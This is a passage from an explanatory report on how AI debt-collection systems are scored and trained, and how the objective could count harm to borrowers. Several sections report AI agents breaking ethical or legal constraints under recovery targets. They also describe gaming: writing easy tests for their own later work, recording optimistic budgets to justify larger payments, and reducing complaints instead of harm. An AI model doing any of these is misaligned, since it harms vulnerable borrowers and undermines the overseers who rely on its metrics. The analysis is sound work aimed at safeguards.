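| Collector | Published score | Rank | Score with equal weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
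| Claude 3.5 | 0.789 | 1 | 0.752 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 2 | 0.688 | 13 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.764 | 6 | 0.765 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.743 | 13 | 0.761 | 2 |
| Human professionals | 0.840 | – | 0.797 | – |

Equal weights are no more objective than the published ones. GPT-4o ranks above Qwen-2.5-7B whenever recovery gets more than about 72% of the weight, and no experiment can settle whether recovery should get that much. But a bank that chose its AI collector from the published ranking would adopt someone else's judgment about how much a debtor's finances matter, probably without noticing.

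The choice of how to weight recovery against debtor health also affects how developers improve a model. Wang and colleagues added one module that plans the negotiation and another that checks each proposal. With a large Qwen model, these modules raised the recovery index from 0.740 to 0.847 and lowered debtor health from 0.771 to 0.706. The published combined score rose by 0.068, but it would have risen by only 0.015 if recovery and debtor health had equal weights.

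With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, the two modules raised recovery from 0.731 to 0.828 but cut debtor health from 0.793 to 0.525. The paper reports this as an improvement in the combined score, from 0.737 to 0.783. If recovery and debtor health were weighted equally, the score would have fallen from 0.761 to 0.643.

The researchers also used the combined score to select training data. They generated several conversations for each debtor, ranked them by the score and trained new versions of the model on the highest-scoring ones. The score, with its four-to-one weighting, thus became part of the training objective as well as a way to compare models.

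### DebtBench and DebtGPT

Wang and colleagues' simulated debtors differ mainly in their finances. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues released DebtBench, a set of 11,000 simulated debtors who also differ in temperament, mood, manner of speaking and knowledge of the law. They tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier as collectors, along with DebtGPT, a small model they had trained for the task.

DebtGPT learned from a reward with two parts:

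reward = a × (how favorable the agreed terms are to the creditor) + b × (how good the conversation was for the debtor)

The weights a and b set the balance between the two parts. Another language model supplies the second part by judging the conversation's empathy, respect, transparency and communication.

To train DebtGPT, the researchers had a model write several possible replies at a point in a conversation. A second model kept the most respectful, transparent and feasible ones. Software then simulated the rest of the conversation from each one and calculated the reward at the end. DebtGPT learned to prefer the replies that led to higher rewards. Unlike scoring one reply at a time, this method accounts for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't account for anything that happens after the conversation ends.

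The table compares DebtGPT with GPT-4o, with the untrained model it started from, and with a version trained without playing out the conversations. The average discount is calculated from the published agreement and collection rates.

| | Untrained model | Trained without playing out conversations | DebtGPT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations ending in agreement | 73.2% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
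| Collection rate | 69.4% | 65.4% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Average discount when the sides agree | 5.2% | 15.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Agreements with sustainable installments | 94.5% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Debtor satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.17 | 7.12 | 7.29 | 7.02 |

The collection rate counts the full amount of each agreement as recovered and each failed conversation as zero, but the simulation doesn't cover whether debtors then make their payments. The rate is therefore close to a count of promises to pay, weighted by their size, and has the same weakness.

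DebtGPT reached more agreements than the untrained model, with almost the same average discount. The version trained without playing out conversations gave discounts almost three times as large. All three started from the same model, so the way developers score replies can strongly affect the terms a borrower gets. The larger discounts did not make the plans more sustainable, perhaps because the payments were due sooner.

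### What satisfaction and affordability scores miss

Rewarding a good conversation sounds like a way to protect borrowers, and it may well discourage insults and threats. It also rewards a model for making terms that favor the creditor feel acceptable. Averages across the tested collectors show how far the feeling can depart from the terms:

| Type of debtor | Share of debtors | Conversations ending in agreement | Agreements with sustainable installments | Satisfaction, out of 10 |
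|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 99.6% | 7.76 |
| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 7.53 |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 95.6% | 6.98 |
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 97.4% | 6.13 |

Helpless debtors had the least sustainable plans but the second-highest satisfaction. Confrontational debtors were the least satisfied, but the plans they did agree to were more likely to be sustainable. Selection may explain part of this, since a debtor who argues may reject a bad plan that a helpless one would accept. A firm that monitored only satisfaction would see little reason to worry about the helpless group.

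The satisfaction scores came from the model DeepSeek-V3, not from debtors. Yang and colleagues checked the model against five people with financial experience on 200 conversations, and nearly 73% of its scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores. This supports using the model as a substitute for those five readers, but it does not show how a person in debt would feel, especially a month later when the second installment is due.

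The affordability test is also weaker than it looks, because it counts installments as sustainable if they take up to 95% of the debtor's income, without deducting living costs. Kelly earns 180 yuan a day, or 5,400 yuan in a 30-day month, so a plan requiring her to pay 5,130 yuan a month would pass. She would have 270 yuan left for rent, food and everything else.

The test for the first payment has the same gap. It adds the debtor's assets to their income up to the due date and allows a payment of up to 85% of the total. If the payment is due in 14 days, Kelly is allowed to pay up to 4,267 yuan, although she has only 2,500 yuan and her wages are late. High scores on these two tests are therefore poor evidence that the plans were affordable. Wang and colleagues' earlier study is better in this respect because its debtors have daily expenses.

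### When is a concession too generous?

Both papers conclude that language models concede too much. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, human professionals recovered more than the models. Yang and colleagues point to large discounts and first payments below the usual industry minimum.

Creditors can reasonably object to lenient models. In both simulations, debtors are instructed to seek better terms, and collectors are warned that debtors may exaggerate. A model that gives a discount to anyone who asks will give it to people who could have paid in full, and the lender may recover the cost from other borrowers. Longer plans can also cost the borrower more interest. Debtors ended up in better financial health with the human professionals than with most of the more lenient models, which suggests that some of the models' concessions were poorly targeted.

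Discounts explain little of the poor collection rates in DebtBench, however. On average, the collectors reached agreement with 65.4% of debtors and had a collection rate of 62.4%. About 35 points of the shortfall from full collection came from conversations that ended without agreement, and three came from discounts.

A borrower could object to the standard that the papers use, because it reflects what a creditor wants. Yang and colleagues instruct the collector to stay firm on discounts, aim for at least 25% of the debt up front and prefer short plans. A model that departs from these rules for someone without an income may be right to do so.

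One of their examples involves Leo, who is unemployed. The untrained model ends with a 20% discount, 15% due within 14 days and 12 monthly installments, although the printed conversation mentions only a 10% discount. DebtGPT gives no discount and gets 20% within 14 days, also with 12 installments. The researchers call DebtGPT's agreement higher quality. If Leo owes 12,000 yuan, the two plans look like this, leaving out interest:

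| | Untrained model | DebtGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Due within 14 days | 1,440 yuan | 2,400 yuan |
| Each of 12 monthly installments | 680 yuan | 800 yuan |
| Total | 9,600 yuan | 12,000 yuan |

If Leo finds work soon, DebtGPT's plan brings in 2,400 yuan more. If he does not, he may stop paying. The creditor would need nine of the 12 larger installments to collect as much as it would from the cheaper plan if he completed it. The simulation ends when Leo agrees, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

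Whether a concession is worthwhile also depends on what the creditor would recover otherwise. A creditor that could otherwise only sell the debt, for perhaps a tenth of the balance, does far better by accepting 80%. But the same discount is wasted on a borrower who has savings and merely forgot to pay.

A fair test of whether the models concede too much would follow real borrowers through their repayment plans and compare how much they paid, which other payments they missed and whether they fell behind again. Neither paper does this. Their results show that the models departed from creditors' preferred terms, but not that those terms were better, even for the creditor.

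### Which rules apply to an AI caller

In the US, a collector generally needs a borrower's consent before an AI agent calls their cellphone, but not before an employee dials it by hand. This is because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

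Lenders can often show consent easily. Under a 2008 FCC ruling, someone who gives a lender their cellphone number when applying for credit has agreed to calls about that debt. Borrowers can later withdraw consent, and they can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. A company making thousands of calls a day therefore has a strong reason to keep accurate records.

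The FCC's 2024 ruling covers AI voices, not a model that negotiates by text or web chat. It also does not require an AI caller to disclose that it is an AI, though the call must identify the business responsible. The ruling's legal force became less certain in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

A borrower's consent to calls from an artificial voice doesn't determine what the caller may demand. Limits on those demands come from rules written with human collectors in mind. Regulation F's call limits apply whether a person or a machine is speaking, and a conversation with an AI agent would presumably start the same seven-day wait as one with an employee. A false threat of a lawsuit is illegal whether a model composes it or a human collector does, as happened at ACE. The UK's ban on pressing people to repay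 in unreasonably large amounts comes closest to regulating the repayment terms themselves.

These rules may be easier to enforce against a model than against a call center. A regulator could run a saved copy of a firm's model against 10,000 simulated debtors, more practice calls than it could put one employee through, and look for false threats, invented deadlines and repayment plans that leave nothing for rent. Simulated debtors like those in DebtBench could be a starting point, if the affordability test subtracted what people need to live on.

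## How could the objective take account of harm to borrowers?

Running a finished model against simulated debtors can reveal unaffordable plans, but by then the software has already learned to propose them. A lender can also change the objective that the software learns from. There are three basic ways to write it:

- Recovery alone: the optimizer chooses the contact policy that collects the most money.
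- Recovery under constraints: it chooses the policy that collects the most money without crossing any stated limit.
- Recovery minus a harm price: it subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of estimated harm to the borrower, then chooses the policy with the highest remaining score.

The reward that Mark and colleagues used counts recovery alone, less the cost of the collector's effort. New York's tax system maximized recovery under constraints. With a harm price, the formula is

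score = M − p × H

where M is the expected money collected, H is the estimated harm and p is the harm price.

### One example, three objectives

A modified version of the earlier example of four contact policies shows how much the choice matters. In this version, all contact is free and each policy has an invented number for harm.

| Contact policy | Money collected | Harm | Score at a harm price of €1 | Score at a harm price of €2 |
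|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | €20 | 0 | €20 | €20 |
| One email | €32 | 1 | €31 | €30 |
| Three calls | €38 | 6 | €32 | €26 |
| Seven calls | €40 | 14 | €26 | €12 |

An optimizer that counts only recovery chooses seven calls. Capping calls at seven doesn't change that choice, but capping them at three makes it choose three. If the objective includes a harm price of €1, three calls score highest, and if the price is €2, the email scores highest.

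The last four calls bring in €2 and add eight units of harm, so they are worth making only if the price is below 25 cents per unit of harm. Three calls score highest at prices from 25 cents to €1.20, and the email scores highest from €1.20 to €12. Above €12, the optimizer doesn't contact the borrower at all. A price that high can be bad even for borrowers, because someone who merely forgot the bill gets no reminder.

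A penalty for estimated harm can adapt to individual borrowers better than a simple cap can. If a borrower has asked for a call about a payment plan, the lender can estimate that the call will do almost no harm, and the optimizer will schedule it.

However, pricing harm can still lead to bad choices if the harm estimates are wrong. Suppose the lender wrongly puts the harm of seven calls at 5 instead of 14. At a price of €1 per unit of harm, the calls now score €35, and the optimizer chooses them. Optimizers are prone to this mistake because they select the highest score, and underestimating harm raises the score. For the same reason, software tends to pick tactics that did well in past records by chance. One precaution is to use the upper end of the plausible range for harm, especially for tactics the lender has rarely tried.

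### Limit or price?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should write non-negotiable requirements as constraints rather than as fixed penalties. Their paper is about deep learning in general, but several of its arguments apply to debt collection.

One advantage of setting a limit on harm is that outsiders can check it. Suppose a lender states that its contact policy will cause no more than one borrower in 100 to miss a rent payment. An auditor with the right data can find out whether that is true. If the lender instead subtracts €50 from its objective for each missed rent payment, it has not committed to any particular number of missed payments. It could later cut the price to €30 and cause more of them, and the change would look like routine tuning.

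Another problem with putting a price on harm is that the optimizer won't choose some reasonable compromises at any price. If three calls brought in €35 instead of €38, seven calls would score highest at any price below about 62 cents per unit of harm, and the email would score highest from there up to €12. No price would lead the optimizer to choose three calls. A limit of six units of harm would, because it rules out seven calls, and three calls collect more than the email.

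The limit on harm has to apply to each borrower, not just to the average. With 100 identical borrowers and an average limit of six units, the optimizer could call 38 of them seven times each and email the other 62. Average harm would be 5.94 units, within the limit, but the 38 people called would each suffer 14 units. The lender would recover an average of €35.04 per borrower, 4 cents more than if it called everyone three times.

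Developers may also need several attempts to find the right penalty for harm. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a penalty that made a neural network meet a size target took seven training runs. They recommend methods that target the limit directly, such as one that raises the penalty while the software is over the limit and lowers it when the software is under. Avoiding trial and error could matter more in debt collection than in most applications, because a lender that searched for the right penalty by experimenting on real borrowers would harm some of them.

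Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that can give way to other goals. They also warn that a model can satisfy a constraint in training but violate it on new data. Collectors could sensibly use constraints for conduct that no amount of money should justify, such as false threats or pressure to borrow from relatives, and penalties for lesser burdens, such as a second email in the same week.

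### Rules that software can enforce

A limit restrains an optimizer only if something enforces it. According to Miller and colleagues, a rules engine in New York's system marked each action as allowed or forbidden for each taxpayer before the optimizer chose. The system could not recommend a forbidden action, no matter how much money that action was expected to bring in.

Developers often give language models their rules as written instructions instead, and a model may not follow them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work scenarios that pressured them to meet a performance target. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and most did so in at least a quarter. The benchmark was designed to expose such failures, so these rates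 do not show how often a working collection agent would break a rule, but they suggest that a collector should not rely on a written instruction when the agent also has a recovery target.

The Thai voice agent that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe has much tighter controls. The model selects from a catalogue that the creditor has approved, with 57 entries in a typical setup, instead of writing its own sentences. Other software fills in details such as the balance. The agent therefore cannot make a threat that is not in the catalogue. The software can also block an account lookup until the person on the phone has confirmed their name, which helps keep the debt private if a relative answers.

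An agent can still use an approved sentence at the wrong moment. To improve the agent's choices, the researchers trained a small model on 2,506 generated conversations and tested it on 43 scenarios from four procedures it had not seen, three of them for debt collection. It passed 15 scenarios before training and 40 afterward. On the procedure least related to its training data, its passes rose from 8 to 18 out of 21. Without this training, a model three times the size passed 37 of the 43, so a firm with better hardware might get much of the same benefit by using a larger model.

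These tests measured whether the agent followed the creditor's procedure in text conversations with a simulated borrower. The agent did not control the rules about when and how often to call. Software could not check 27 of the 35 constraints in a representative deployment, and the tests left these out.

Some of the rules that software can check would protect borrowers, such as a limit on how many times the agent may ask for payment during a call. With a limit of two, the Chinese lender's automated caller could not have asked the third time, when the borrower who had no money finally said "uh-huh".

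The researchers also found that an agent can score well by following a faulty procedure. They had generated the training conversations and the tests from the same document, so a mistake in it could affect both. Their audit found 11 defects in the procedures and the material derived from them. The tests exposed eight, including one that revealed the balance to an unverified caller in about 1% of generated conversations. One of the three that the tests missed appeared in three procedures and recorded a call as a success if the customer stayed silent.

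If a defect counted calls on which nobody spoke as successes, an optimizer rewarded by the lender for recorded successes could learn to favor those calls. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why someone who did not write the procedure should write some of the tests.

### The price of losing a customer

Researchers have already designed collection software with something like a penalty for harming borrowers, based on the customers a bank loses. *A novel collection optimisation solution maximising long-term profits* (Duman, Ecevit and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built for an international bank. The model maximized long-term revenue from customers instead of short-term collections, and accounted for customers who leave because of how the bank collects.

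*Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* used a reward that also counts lost customers, and tested several values for the future profit a bank could lose when a customer leaves. Overall, the method only roughly matched the bank's existing rules, so the study does not show that counting lost customers in the reward makes a bank better off.

This approach also gives borrowers very unequal protection. Suppose each unit of harm in the four-policy example makes a customer one percentage point more likely to leave. Seven calls then raise the chance of leaving by 14 points. If the bank expects €200 in future profit from the customer, those calls cost it €28 on average, equivalent to a harm price of €2 per unit.

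| Future profit expected from the customer | Equivalent harm price | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | €2 | One email |
| €100 | €1 | Three calls |
| €0 | €0 | Seven calls |
| –€100 | –€1 | Seven calls |

The same calls harm all four customers equally, but the objective protects only the first two. The bank expects to lose money on the last customer, so the objective counts driving that customer away as a gain and scores seven calls at €54, although they bring in only €40.

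People who are behind on payments are probably more likely than other customers to be in the bottom two rows. Some would be profitable but have nowhere else to borrow, so they will not leave however badly the bank treats them. An outside agency or debt buyer usually expects no future business from the borrower, so its price is zero. Yang and colleagues found a similar divide in their microloan study, where the gentler policies worked best for borrowers from good socio-economic backgrounds.

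Counting lost customers as well as money recovered is better than counting recovery alone. Banks can easily see when customers leave, and the risk of losing them gives banks a financial reason to press some borrowers less hard. But the objective then counts only the bank's own loss, which can be small when the harm to the borrower is large.

### Looking further ahead

The objective could also count payments over a longer period, which corrects for tactics that only bring payments forward. At the Chinese lender, for example, most of the human callers' early lead over software disappeared once Choi and colleagues counted a full year of payments.

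A longer horizon has little effect if the formula discounts later payments as steeply as Mark and colleagues' formula did, because the optimizer will still tend to select a large payment now over an affordable two-year plan.

Looking ahead also makes new kinds of gaming possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that software trained over several steps can learn to set up a high score in advance, for example by writing easy tests for its own later work. A collection agent might record an optimistic budget for a borrower during one call and use it to justify a large payment in the next.

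The horizon should also cover the borrower's finances. If it covers only the lender's accounts, it effectively ends when the borrower clears the debt, and any later bankruptcy does not count. A lender could follow borrowers' credit reports for another year and include new missed payments in its estimate of harm. But the lender would have to wait a year to learn whether a contact policy was harmful, and by then it might have used the policy on thousands of people.

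### Credit only for payments that contact caused

A lender can also stop rewarding software for money that would have come in anyway. In the four-policy example, the borrower pays an average of €20 with no contact, so the objective would count only €12 for the email, €18 for three calls and €20 for seven calls.

Seven calls still score highest because the software has subtracted the same €20 from every option. This change helps a lender avoid calling people who were about to pay, but it does not reduce the pressure on those it does call. The lender still needs a limit or a harm price to reduce that pressure.

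The method also depends on a fair measure of what borrowers would pay without calls. A firm could make its calls look more effective by turning off app reminders for the comparison group. If that group's average payment fell from €20 to €15, seven calls would appear to add €25 instead of €20. The comparison group should therefore keep the usual statements, reminders and ways to pay.

### Limits that follow the person

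Limits on contact protect borrowers better if they apply to each person instead of each debt. An agency collecting four debts from one person could make 28 calls a week under a weekly limit of seven per debt, but only seven if the limit applied per person.

An optimizer would then probably use all seven calls on the debt likely to bring in the most. The borrower might hear about a €2,000 card balance every day and learn of a €300 medical bill only when the lawsuit arrives. To prevent this, the firm could require at least one clear notice about each debt before taking any further action on it.

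A firm could also get around a limit by switching to texts, calling relatives or moving some of the debts to another agency. A creditor can close these gaps by counting every kind of contact, including contact with other people, across all the agencies it uses. It cannot count calls from unrelated creditors without sharing data about the borrower, which creates privacy risks.

### An affordability test before any plan

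A limit on contact does not prevent a single polite call from ending in a repayment plan the borrower can't afford. To prevent this, the software needs an affordability test that a plan must pass before the agent can accept it. Yang and colleagues checked whether DebtGPT's plans were affordable, but its reward did not directly depend on the result.

The test of whether a borrower can afford a repayment plan should subtract living costs from income, which the original test did not do. If Kelly, the simulated debtor, spends 5,000 of her 5,400 yuan a month on essentials, she can afford monthly installments of at most 400 yuan.

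Software could learn to pass this test by persuading people to report lower expenses. The TSB employee did much the same by removing money for children's clothes from a customer's budget. A minimum allowance for living costs that neither employees nor software can reduce would make this harder. The test should also cover settlements and one-time payments, since the damage in Missouri followed deals that required a lot of cash at once.

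A plan can also pass a monthly affordability test but be very expensive overall. If Kelly owes 12,000 yuan at 2% interest a month and pays 400 yuan a month, she will take almost four years to clear the debt and pay about 18,500 yuan in total. A good test therefore also needs a limit on the total cost, and a lender may have to cut the interest to meet it.

Lenders could fairly object that borrowers might exaggerate their expenses to get smaller payments. Asking for proof would reduce this, but it takes time and may put off people who already struggle with paperwork. A lender could accept ordinary expenses without proof and check only unusual ones.

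### Measuring harm without discouraging complaints

Complaints are an obvious measure of harm because firms already record them. But an optimizer can reduce complaints without reducing harm. Suppose a lender subtracts €50 for each complaint and compares two policies, each used on 100 borrowers:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers harmed | 20 | 30 |
| Share of them who complain | 20% | 5% |
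| Complaints | 4 | 1.5 |
| Penalty | €200 | €75 |

If the penalty is based on complaints, a policy can harm more people and still get a smaller penalty. It might send messages that make the complaints page harder to find, or put more pressure on people who rarely complain. An optimizer that tests enough layouts and target groups could arrive at such a policy by itself.

Surveys of randomly chosen borrowers are harder to game, especially if an outside organization runs them and the collection software cannot predict who will take part. Borrowers could say whether they skipped a bill, borrowed from family or felt threatened. Credit reports would provide some evidence about those who do not answer.

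A lender could test whether a new collection policy harms borrowers more than its old one by randomly assigning borrowers to the new policy or to a holdout group that stays on the old one, then comparing their missed bills as well as their payments. Even with random assignment, comparing payments alone would not be enough, because a higher recovery rate, the main result that Liu and colleagues report for the Bank of Shanghai, does not show whether borrowers were harmed.

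A lender can also run a test that is unlikely to find a problem, by including too few borrowers, stopping before the second installment is due, or choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results. Publishing the planned sample size, length and outcomes in advance would make this harder. Tests can also harm borrowers, for example if the comparison group misses a useful reminder, so every group should still receive information about hardship programs.

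### Who should set the harm price?

Lenders and their software suppliers currently make most of the decisions about how much weight the objective gives to borrowers. NetMind's *Delivering Real-World AI Impact* describes a collection system whose reward balances recovery, cost and "user experience". The company claims that the software improved repayment by 15–25% over the client's earlier algorithm and made fewer redundant contacts, though these are its own figures. It also says it can retrain the system to be "more aggressive or conservative", so a client can ask for more pressure by changing a number that borrowers never see.

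A lender would say that it should set the price, because it knows its customers and loses money when it makes mistakes. It can see which borrowers respond to a reminder and how much a gentler policy would cost. In the four-policy example, sending one email instead of making seven calls costs the lender €8 per borrower, and it may pass some of that cost on to other customers or lend less to risky ones.

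A lender acting alone will tend to count only the harm to borrowers that leads to lost customers, complaints or fines for the lender. Competition makes this worse. If a client chooses between collection agencies by recovery rate, an agency that gives harm a high weight in its objective may lose the contract to one that gives it none.

The price that the objective puts on pressure should reflect how much the pressure harms the borrower, but that harm is hard to measure in euros. Someone with €10 left until payday might offer only €1 to stop a week of calls, because they cannot spare more, while a richer person might offer €50. A price based on such offers would give the least protection to people with the least money. Asking people how much compensation they would want for putting up with the calls avoids some of this problem, although their answers could be very high.

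It may be fairer to ask people as they take out a loan, before they know whether they will fall behind, how much contact from the lender they would accept. At that point they have a reason to want both cheap credit and decent treatment if they miss payments. Many would probably accept a reminder and perhaps a few calls, but fewer would accept four extra calls that bring the lender only €2.

A regulator would say that every firm should face the same minimum penalty for harm, so that no firm loses business by treating borrowers better. A regulator can also act for people who have no bargaining power, such as those whose lender sold their debt to a company they did not choose. But regulators know less than lenders about individual borrowers and update their rules slowly. A single penalty would also suit some borrowers badly, since the same call may be a minor nuisance to one person and frightening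 to another.

The best arrangement is probably for regulators to set limits on the most serious harms and a minimum penalty in the objective for the rest, with lenders free to set a higher penalty. Borrowers' own reports should be the main evidence of how much harm each tactic does.

Regulators would also have to check how lenders turn that evidence into numbers. Otherwise, a lender required to use a price of €2 could halve all its harm estimates, and its software would go back to making three calls instead of sending one email.
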